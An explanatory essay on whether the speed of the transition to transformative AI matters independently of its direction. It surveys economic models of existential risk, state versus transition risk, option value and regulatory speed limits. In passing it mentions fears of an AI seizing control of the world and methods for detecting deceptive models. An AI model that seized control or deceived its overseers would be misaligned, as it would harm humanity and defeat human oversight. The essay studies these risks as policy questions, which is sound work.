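# Does the speed of the transition to transformative AI matter, apart from its direction?

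## What it means to say that speed matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most debate about it concerns direction, meaning which technologies people develop, in what order, and towards what end state. A separate question is pace, or how much change happens per unit of time. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think the pace of the transition affects how well it goes, even if the technologies and the end state are the same. If they are right, a government could aim for a good end state and still do great harm by moving towards it too quickly or too slowly. The public calls in 2026 for "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, depend on some version of this claim.

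In *Transformative AI issues not just misalignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, lists speed among the issues that might matter in their own right, because human society may adapt badly to rapid and radical advances. He also sets out one form of the contrary view, which has some appeal. On this view, AI will mainly speed up science and technology, people will do what they did before, good and bad, and the world will reach much the same future sooner.

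### Pace and timing

The pace of the transition is different from its timing, the date at which transformative AI arrives. A transition could begin in 2030 and take forty years, or begin in 2050 and take three. The philosopher Toby Ord separates the two mathematically in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He represents the value of human civilisation at each moment t as a curve v(t), and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, v*(t) = v(t + δ), so every later stage arrives δ years sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally, v*(t) = v(γt), with γ greater than 1. With γ = 1.01, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

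The opposite of an advancement is a delay, and the opposite of a speed-up is a slow-down. A one-year moratorium on new AI models would be a delay if work then resumed at the old rate from where it had stopped. A permanent limit on the computing power that companies may use for research would be a slow-down. Ord adds that an apparent speed-up is really an advancement if somebody would have found the same way of speeding things up a little later, because finding it now only brings the later stages forward. He thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, which happened independently in at least five parts of the world.

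### Three speeds within one transition

Suppose an AI model learns within a year to read medical scans better than radiologists. Hospitals might take ten years to buy it, connect it to their records and trust it. Medical schools, liability law and patients' expectations might take a generation to adapt. The speed of the transition can therefore mean how fast capabilities improve, how fast they spread through the economy or how fast society changes as a result.

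AI development and the economy can move at very different speeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train AI models with the efficiency of the training methods, was growing more than tenfold a year. By contrast, income per head in the most advanced economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, according to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. The report considers whether AI could push the growth of world output above 30% a year. A quantity growing at that rate would double in under three years, rather than the 35 it takes at 2%.

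The economist Philip Trammell argues that GDP is a much worse proxy for an ideal index of economic or technological progress than most of its users suppose. Social change has no agreed unit of measurement. Anyone who says that AI is going too fast needs to say which speed they mean, because the remedies differ. For example, a limit on research slows the development of capabilities, while a licensing rule for hospitals slows only the spread of capabilities that already exist.

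### A test for independence

To find out whether speed matters apart from direction, we have to vary the speed while keeping the direction fixed. Suppose people in two worlds develop the same technologies in the same order and aim for the same end state, but one world takes fifty years and the other takes five. Speed matters in its own right if more people suffer or die along the way in one world, or if a catastrophe prevents one of them from reaching the end state. If the two worlds fare equally well, the effects that seemed to come from speed really came from direction.

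Speed can easily fail this test. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process accelerated by the same factor, the same events would happen faster and history would take the same course. For example, suppose automation displaces 30% of workers over thirty years, one percentage point a year, and each of them needs three years to retrain. At any time, about 3% of the workforce is retraining. If everything happens twice as fast, displacement takes fifteen years, retraining takes eighteen months, and the share is still about 3%. But if displacement takes three years and retraining still takes three, the share climbs to nearly 30%.

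In this example, each displaced worker loses three years whether the transition is slow or fast, so the total time lost is the same. The fast case is worse only if harm grows more than proportionally with the number of people out of work at once, for example because insurance funds run out of money or elections turn hostile. Speed can therefore do this kind of damage only if there is a lag, but a lag alone isn't enough.

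Human thought and conversation are obvious candidates for processes that would lag. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 packed into ten years. In that world the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Those ten years would be harder to handle than the original century only because people would still think and talk at their normal speed. It would be like living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Other processes could also lag, since legislatures and courts keep to timetables, retraining takes years, and a new generation takes two or three decades to grow up. Safety research is a less clear case, because AI models may speed up parts of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could improve decisions,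 but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

If people did everything twice as fast, the only differences would come from processes whose speed they do not control. A patient with ten years to live would be more likely to survive until a cure was found, and the chance of an asteroid striking before the transition ended would halve.

Ord mentions in passing that one could describe civilisation as a point moving through a space whose dimensions include technological capacity, coordination and wisdom, and that two civilisations might trace the same path at different speeds. If the description covers everything, they pass through identical states and differ only in how long they stay in each. Speed can make a further difference only if "the same path" refers to technology alone, so that coordination and wisdom can fall behind. The claim that speed matters apart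 from direction is therefore largely a claim that technology can advance faster than other things, such as coordination and wisdom.

### Polanyi and the enclosures

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the speed of a change matters apart from its direction, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. His example was the English enclosures, in which landowners took over common land, turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture and tore down the houses of the poor. The Crown resisted enclosure from at least the 1490s until the 1640s. Landowners evaded the laws by having their own servants sworn onto juries or by ploughing a single furrow across a field. The laws did not stop enclosure in the end, and nineteenth-century historians concluded that they had been futile.

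Polanyi thought that these historians had missed the purpose of the laws. A measure that fails to stop a development may still slow it down, and "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". He accepted that more pasture meant more wool, which supported a weaving industry and led eventually to cotton and the Industrial Revolution. But evicted families first had to find another living, in trades connected with the change or in work created by growing foreign trade. Whether they could find one depended on what Polanyi called "the relative rates of change and adjustment". He argued that if the Tudors and early Stuarts had let enclosure run freely, it might have ruined the country instead of eventually enriching it. He also gave a practical reason for attending to the rate, which is that people may be able to control it even though the direction is often beyond their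 control.

The enclosure example is close to an ideal illustration of the independence test, with one trend, one destination and two possible speeds, but it is weaker as evidence. Polanyi conceded that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it, which is hard to reconcile with his view that royal policy slowed it enough to save the country. Nobody can observe how enclosure would have gone without the Crown's resistance. The Crown also relieved the victims and tried to steer the process in a less destructive direction, so some of the credit may belong to those efforts rather than to the slower pace.

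Russia's transition from communism presents the same difficulty. In the foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz cited it as a case of rapid transformation destroying old safety nets before people had built new ones. The Russian economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from 2% to nearly 50%. Stiglitz blamed the speed of the reforms, but he also blamed their order, since the reformers introduced a market economy before the government had put the necessary laws and institutions in place. Slower reforms in the same order might also have failed, so we can't separate the effects of speed and order in the Russian case.

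### Why the cost of delay can be small and speed still matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) appears to make speed a side issue, although it begins with an argument for moving as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10^13 potential lives. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing therefore seems bound to push technology forward, almost regardless of what else is sacrificed.

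Bostrom rejects the conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. Such a delay would therefore remove only a minute fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction would remove all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

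On this argument, the direct loss from waiting is negligible, but the indirect effects of speed are enormous. By Bostrom's estimate of the trade-off, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion, and harmful on balance if it raises the probability by more than that. Whether delay lowers or raises the probability depends on whether the danger lies mostly in remaining at the present level of technology (state risk) or in moving to a new one (transition risk).

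The claim that delay does little harm also depends on a moral premise, which the "person-affecting" view rejects. On that view, people have obligations mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway, and a life that never begins is no loss. Many people now alive will die of old age unless advanced medicine arrives soon. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view should care about speed, and should weigh deaths from ageing against the chance of a catastrophe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group commentary on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, adds that once people now alive have a reasonable chance of living very long lives, they have far more to lose in a catastrophe, so the case for hurrying weakens even on the person-affecting view.

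Ord instead calculates the value of moving all kinds of progress forward together, moral and institutional as well as technical. This value depends on how humanity's future ends. The end may have a fixed date, as when the sun burns out, or it may come from human activity, for example through a lethal technology, in which case faster progress brings it closer. In the table, v₀ is the value of civilisation per year now, v_τ its value per year at the end, v̄ the average, and τ the length of the future in years.

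| Change | Gain if the end date is fixed | Gain if progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δ years | (v_τ − v₀) δ | −v₀ δ |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ) τ | −v̄ (1 − 1/γ) τ |

Advancing progress by one year removes a year at the present quality of life. If the end date of humanity is fixed, a year at the final quality replaces it, but if the end also comes a year earlier, the lost year is not replaced. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving: the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. If all of progress speeds up and the end comes correspondingly sooner, people spend less time at every level of quality, so a 1% speed-up reduces the value of the future by about 1%, provided that this value is positive.

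Combining the two entries in the first row gives an expected gain from an advancement of (p·v_τ − v₀) δ, where p is the probability that the end date is fixed. This gain is positive only when p exceeds v₀/v_τ. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a probability above 10% is enough. The table also shows why it is a mistake to treat pace and timing as the same thing, since the value of a speed-up grows with the length of the future and the value of an advancement does not.

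Ord's formulas cannot settle whether speed matters independently, because they assume that everything advances together, so nothing falls behind. Ord acknowledges that this assumption leaves out some effects. An advancement might avoid some of the risk from the period it skips, which could make it worthwhile even when human activity causes humanity's end. Real efforts to advance progress also move some fields more than others, which can reduce or increase existential risk. The effects of such changes in risk scale with the whole length of the future, so they could easily outweigh the effects in the table.

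### Haste and the choice of path

In *The first future and the best future* (2024), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that care might deserve priority over speed even if there were no risk of extinction. Her earlier case for slowing AI, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), addressed readers who fear that a machine might seize control of the world and annihilate humanity. The 2024 essay argues instead that many different AI futures are possible and that the systems people build now shape the ones that come next. Grace expects, for example, that events would unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain than if it resembled GPT. She writes that people who want maximum speed are "asking to take the first future to which there is a path", and that it would be a coincidence if the first were also the best. Lizka,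 in *The first type of transformative AI*, likewise makes priorities depend on which kind of AI has its large effects first.

The argument needs two premises that Grace does not defend at length. People must use the extra time to compare paths, and they must then choose a better path than they would have chosen in haste. Neither is guaranteed. *Superintelligence 27* gives a more concrete mechanism, taken from Bostrom. When computer hardware improves quickly, developers can rely more on brute force and need less understanding to build machine intelligence. Small projects, which are less likely to be careful about safety, can also compete with large ones. The speed of hardware progress therefore changes what kind of AI people build and who builds it. According to the same commentary, a slower take-off may allow better control but also makes several rival powers more likely to emerge, which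 Bostrom regards as bad.

Strictly speaking, Grace's argument fails the independence test, because haste does harm by selecting the direction. If the technologies and their order are held fixed, the effect she describes disappears. The argument still matters to governments, but the remedy depends on whether they can choose technologies directly. A government that can do so has no need, on this argument, to limit speed. It could practise differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Where a government can't choose, a situation Polanyi thought common, slowing down may be the only way it can influence direction. For speed to matter with direction held fixed, the harm must have another source, such as a danger that builds up with time or a limit on adaptation capacity, the ability of people and institutions to adjust before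 serious harm is done. For example, a fast transition may leave displaced workers too little time to retrain, even if a slower one would produce the same machines.

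## How the speed of progress changes total risk

Economists describe a danger that builds up with time by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the cumulative risk X is the area under its curve, and X determines the probability of survival:

X = ∫ h(t) dt

Probability of survival = e^(−X)

Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for 20 years. Then X is 0.2, and the probability of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The probability of catastrophe is about 18%, rather than 20%, because the risk in later years counts only if the world has survived the earlier ones. If the danger lasts 10 years instead, X is 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5%.

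Even a low hazard will almost certainly destroy a civilisation eventually if it never falls. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Permanent survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough that X, the total hazard over all time, is finite.

### Risk from the level of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this arithmetic to argue that people who worry about human survival should usually want faster technological progress. All the danger in its simplest model is state risk, because the model assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. For example, a world that can engineer viruses but can't detect new outbreaks is in danger for as long as that remains true, however quickly it got there.

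Let s be the speed of progress, dA/dt. Crossing a small stretch of technology dA takes dA/s years, so we can add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator. Doubling the speed over any stretch halves the time spent there, and therefore the stretch's contribution to X. If the hazard along a stretch is 1% a year, crossing it in 10 years instead of 20 cuts the probability of catastrophe from 18% to 9.5%, as in the example above.

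Even when faster progress lowers total risk, it can look more dangerous at the time. Suppose a world faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year for 50 years, then 1% each year for 20 years, and is safe afterwards. Faster progress shortens the first period to 25 years but leaves the second unchanged. After 45 years, the probability that a catastrophe has happened is 20% in the faster world and 4% in the slower one. But the faster world is now safe, while the slower one still has most of its risk ahead and will end up at 22%. The faster path is therefore better for permanent survival, even though it is worse for someone who cares only about the next 45 years.

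This argument holds only if progress eventually leads to safety. If the hazard instead settles at a positive level, X is infinite, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed, and faster progress may only bring it forward. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which transformative AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the hazard rises with consumption towards a fixed limit. In that case, accelerating growth raises the hazard rate. Stopping progress permanently would also lead to an eventual catastrophe if the present hazard is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

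The model also assumes, as Ord's formulas do, that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where it doesn't. The hazard is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as safeguards improve. Safeguards improve at a fixed rate over time, however fast technology grows, so that x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. Faster progress is fatal in this example because safeguards lag behind technology, much as retraining lagged behind automation in the earlier example of displaced workers. The result that speed is safe therefore holds only if safeguards advance with technology.

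### Risk from the advance itself

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk, which he called step risk. The EA Forum's short reference entry *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, because the threat arises when people begin moving to a new state. According to the entry, the total danger of a step does not generally depend on how long the step takes. If that is right, classifying AI as a step risk gives no reason to prefer slower or faster progress.

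Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other possibilities by making the hazard depend on speed raised to a power, b:

h = f(A) · s^b

X = ∫ f(A) · s^(b−1) dA

Faster progress raises the hazard per year but shortens the exposure to it. If the speed doubles, the hazard per year is multiplied by 2^b and the time halves, so X is multiplied by 2^(b−1). The table shows how the risk changes if progress that would take 20 years, with an X of 0.1 (a 9.5% probability of catastrophe), takes 10 years instead.

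| Value of b | Change in yearly hazard | New X | New probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | none | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 1 | × 2 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 2 | × 4 | 0.20 | 18% |

Speed doesn't affect cumulative transition risk when b is 1. Slowing down reduces the risk if b is above 1 and increases it if b is below 1. With b = 2, going through the same stretch of progress twice as fast doubles the cumulative risk.

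Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret new technologies as draws from Bostrom's urn, in which some balls would destroy the civilisation that draws them. If the exponent b is 1, the danger of each draw doesn't depend on how many others are made at the same time. If b is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. This could happen if a company released two new models in the same month but had only enough engineers to monitor one properly. An exponent above 1 is thus one way to represent limited adaptation capacity.

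The choice of b matters for existing public arguments. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post about Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than 20 shortens people's exposure to the risks. That is correct if the danger comes from living with each generation of AI. But if it comes from the steps themselves, both schedules have the same cumulative risk when b is 1, and the five-year schedule has four times as much as the 20-year one when b is 2.

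If all the danger comes from new technologies and b is 1, halving the speed of development leaves total risk unchanged, but a permanent stop avoids the risk from every technology not yet developed. A temporary pause only postpones those risks, unless people use the time to reduce them. While development is stopped, any state risk continues at the level it had reached, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

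### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for the growth that AI could bring. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. He treats the growth and risk from all those years as arriving at once, so the only decision is how many years' worth to accept.

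Continuing to use AI is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, a ratio of about six. People should stop using AI when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is ten if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%.

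How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, η. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Jones's planner uses AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is five, which is below six, so the planner does not use AI at all.

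Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, people face the risk of extinction once, when they adopt AI. With η at 2 and growth of 10%, Jones finds that they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29%.

Jones's calculations cannot show whether speed matters, because total risk in his first model depends on the ratio of yearly risk to growth. If AI doubled both, people would reach the same consumption in half the time, at the same total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner class this model as the case b = 1, where yearly risk is proportional to growth raised to the power b. With b = 2, doubling growth from 10% to 20% would quadruple yearly risk from 1% to 4%. Growth divided by risk would fall from ten to five, so a gamble worth taking at 10% growth would no longer be worth taking at 20%.

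Jones also acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and delay. He writes that it might be best to wait until people can reduce the risk no further, and do the calculation then. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likewise treats timing as part of the decision, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

### How wealth buys safety

Jones takes the yearly risk as given, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model lets society reduce it by giving up consumption. Each year a planner chooses the share x of potential consumption to keep and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production process or funding pandemic detection. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α · x^β, where A is the level of technology and β > α > 0. New technology therefore raises the risk unless the planner gives up a larger share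 of consumption.

A poor society spends nothing on safety, because its people badly need the consumption and the future that safety would protect is worth less. As society gets richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford clean air.

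In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard reaches about 0.1% a year in 2024 and begins to fall about 25 years later. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in 2024 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small but permanent gain. They chose some of the parameters to produce a clear picture, so the turning point is not a forecast. Permanent survival in the model also requires η above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep X finite.

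Faster progress reduces state risk, with or without policy, because less time is spent at each level of technology. Policy adds a reason to expect the hazard to fall towards zero. Without such a reason, the idea that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" is largely an assertion, as the philosopher David Thorstad has complained. Policy also strengthens the benefit of speed, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and spend more on protecting it now.

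The results on transition risk depend much more on policy. Without policy, a brief acceleration raises total risk whenever b is above 1. Once an optimal planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(η − 1), which is 5 for the values of β and η in the simulation. The threshold rises because the same sacrifice reduces the risk of every experiment under way at the time, so protecting two simultaneous experiments requires no more sacrifice than protecting one.

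Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the model exaggerates this advantage. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many biological experiments at once, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety work probably includes both kinds of protection. A method for detecting deception that worked on every model would be like wastewater monitoring, while testing each new model before release is more like equipping each laboratory.

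A more serious problem is that the planner has no rivals. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, about an early version of the work, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. Companies and governments developing AI do compete, so the objection has some force here. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth, as it is in their own example of safeguards tied to the calendar.

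In the model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. The model is therefore not an argument against regulation, although people sometimes use it that way.

### Which kind of risk AI poses

Whether faster AI progress raises or lowers total risk depends on how much of the danger is state risk, and on the value of b for the rest. Existing models of AI use assumed values for both. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) divides the danger at full speed equally between state risk and transition risk, and assumes that b is 1. The model's 75% probability of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan stresses that these inputs are judgments rather than estimates, and notes that surveys of AI researchers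 give medians of 5 to 10% for the risk.

Even so, in the scenario the risk added by slowing down depends on when it happens. State risk is about 0.2% a month at the start of Gan's 18 months, so a month's pause then adds very little risk. By the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, and a month's pause would carry a 45% probability of catastrophe unless safety research reduced the hazard in the meantime. A government that wanted extra time would do much better to take it early.

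Evidence could in principle replace some of these assumptions. To look for state risk, researchers could follow models whose capabilities have stopped changing. If serious incidents continue at a steady rate, the danger accumulates with time. If they cluster in the weeks after each new model appears and then fade, the danger comes mainly from the transition. To estimate b, researchers would need to compare developers who passed through the same level of capability at different speeds. If developers who moved twice as fast had twice as many incidents a month, b is about 1, and if they had four times as many, b is about 2. The unit of capability doesn't affect this estimate, because rescaling A changes f(A) but not b.

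In practice the comparison is difficult. A developer who reaches a given capability level second can learn from the first one's mistakes, but may also be less careful. Across the industry, capabilities, speed and the number of users can rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers also have no existential catastrophes to study, so they would have to assume that speed affects small incidents and large ones in the same way.

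Waiting also carries risks from sources other than AI. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligent AI could reduce the dangers of synthetic biology and other advanced technologies, so those dangers would last longer if it came later. He concludes that delaying it tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to increase total risk if AI risk is relatively low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) addresses the wider question of whether faster science can reduce existential risk, and puts the chance that it can at about 50:50.

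In the revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Slowing progress would therefore increase the risk only if progress is currently slower than the safest rate. If the safest rate were 3% a year and AI pushed growth to 30%, slowing down would reduce the risk. The paper's conclusion doesn't by itself support the reading in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

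## Learning before an irreversible step: the case for speed limits

Most of the models in the previous section treat the danger as known. Jones's planner, for example, knows the yearly risk of extinction and only has to decide whether the growth is worth it. Nobody actually knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, but people may learn more over time. If a step is irreversible, the chance to learn before taking it has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

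### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. Each period of use brings a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 3 if it is bad, and people who have adopted a bad technology cannot stop using it. There are two periods, which count equally, and waiting one period reveals whether the technology is good or bad.

If society adopts the technology now, its expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 a period, or 0.4 over both. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period. In the second, it adopts only if the technology is good, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting gives up 0.8 of expected benefit in the first period but avoids 1.2 of expected harm over the two, so its expected gain is 0.4 higher.

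This result depends on irreversibility. If society could drop a bad technology after one period, adopting now would be worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, more than the value of waiting. Even with an irreversible technology, society should adopt at once if the probability that it is good exceeds six-sevenths, or about 86%.

Now suppose a firm makes the decision and bears only half the harm. By adopting at once, it expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 a period, or 1.0 over both, against 0.8 from waiting, so it adopts at once. It would do so whenever the probability of a good technology exceeded 75%. Between 75% and 86%, the firm adopts at once although society would do better to wait, even if everyone agrees about the risk.

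### Learning by waiting

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

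Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each quiet year is mildly reassuring, and μ falls according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ of 5% a year, which means it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

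In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, damage is one to five times a sector's output, and there is a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

A better technology can spread more slowly, because a technology that improves faster can do more damage when disaster strikes, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. On the same numbers, faster improvement means that the first sectors switch after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones switch much later. If the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption throughout.

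The model therefore separates two of the speeds from the first section, how fast capabilities improve and how fast the economy adopts them. If the possible damage is large, adoption should usually be slower when capabilities improve faster. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm its firms impose on others would correct this, but the government would have to know the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler measure, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster looks low enough.

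The 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they rest on the assumption that time alone brings information. In the model, a quiet year is equally reassuring whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does.

### Learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if people can discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, society chooses a scale of adoption, x, between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period is also x, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

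The table applies both kinds of learning to the technology in the two-period example. Where people learn by waiting, they still know the answer for certain after one period.

| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Best scale in the first period | Expected gain over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | No | None | 0.8 |
| By waiting | Yes | Full | 1.0 |
| By doing | No | Two-thirds | 0.47 |
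| By doing | Yes | Full | 1.0 |

When people learn by doing and cannot undo adoption, the expected gain is 0.2 + 0.8x − 0.6x², where x is the share of users who adopt first. The gain is highest when x is two-thirds. If the technology is harmful, society then has a two-thirds chance of discovering this in time to withhold it from the remaining third of users. Waiting for a period and then adopting would be worth only 0.2, because society would know no more than before.

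Learning by doing can justify trying a technology even when society expects to lose from it at first. Suppose the probability of harm is 30% and adoption is reversible. Full adoption then has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but the information it provides brings an expected gain of 0.7 in the second. If society could not learn from the trial, it should not adopt the technology at all.

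Acemoglu and Lensman would thus delay adoption in cases where Gans would speed it up. They disagree largely about how information arrives and whether people can reverse their decisions, and the facts may differ from one use of AI to another. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, but it would be much harder to learn there how pupils will study once they all have AI tutors. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but has wider effects on behaviour once people use it. Reversibility also varies. A hospital can stop using an AI model that reads scans, but a company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after publishing them.

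### Testing before release

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote this remark in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and propose a more cautious way of learning by doing. A regulator would first decide whether a developer may release a model to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator would either approve wider release or make the developer withdraw the model.

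A larger test is more likely to reveal harm but exposes more people to it. Without outside intervention, developers run tests that are too large or skip testing, because they ignore most of the harm to others and expect less of it than the rest of society does.

This optimism is also why taxes work badly. If the government charges developers for harm after it happens, a developer who believes its model is harmless expects to pay nothing and releases it. A tax charged in advance has to be higher for more optimistic developers, who can lower their bills by pretending to be worried. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a case of a developer limiting itself.

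They also conclude that when release is irreversible, testing is useless and the regulator should either permit or forbid the release. They reach this conclusion because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which leaves no later decision for a test to inform. In Gans's model, a partial release is useful even though nobody can undo it, because society can still decide not to extend it.

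### Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit

If people learned only by doing, there would be little reason to limit speed as such, because they would know the same things at a given level of technology whether they took five years or fifty to reach it. Koh and Sanguanmoo studied this case in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) and arrived at a hard quota on the level of technology, below which developers may experiment freely. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), they added learning by waiting, and the quota became a limit that changes over time.

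The model can be drawn as a graph with time on the horizontal axis and the level of technology on the vertical axis. The level can represent how far a developer has developed a technology or how widely it has deployed it. The developer's path can rise or stay flat but never fall, because the technology is irreversible. The developer learns both by raising the level (learning by doing) and by letting time pass (learning by waiting).

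A developer who takes a technology to a high level early and one who keeps it at a low level for years learn different things, and neither necessarily knows more. Even their combined knowledge may miss something, such as a side effect that appears only after the technology has been at a high level for a long time.

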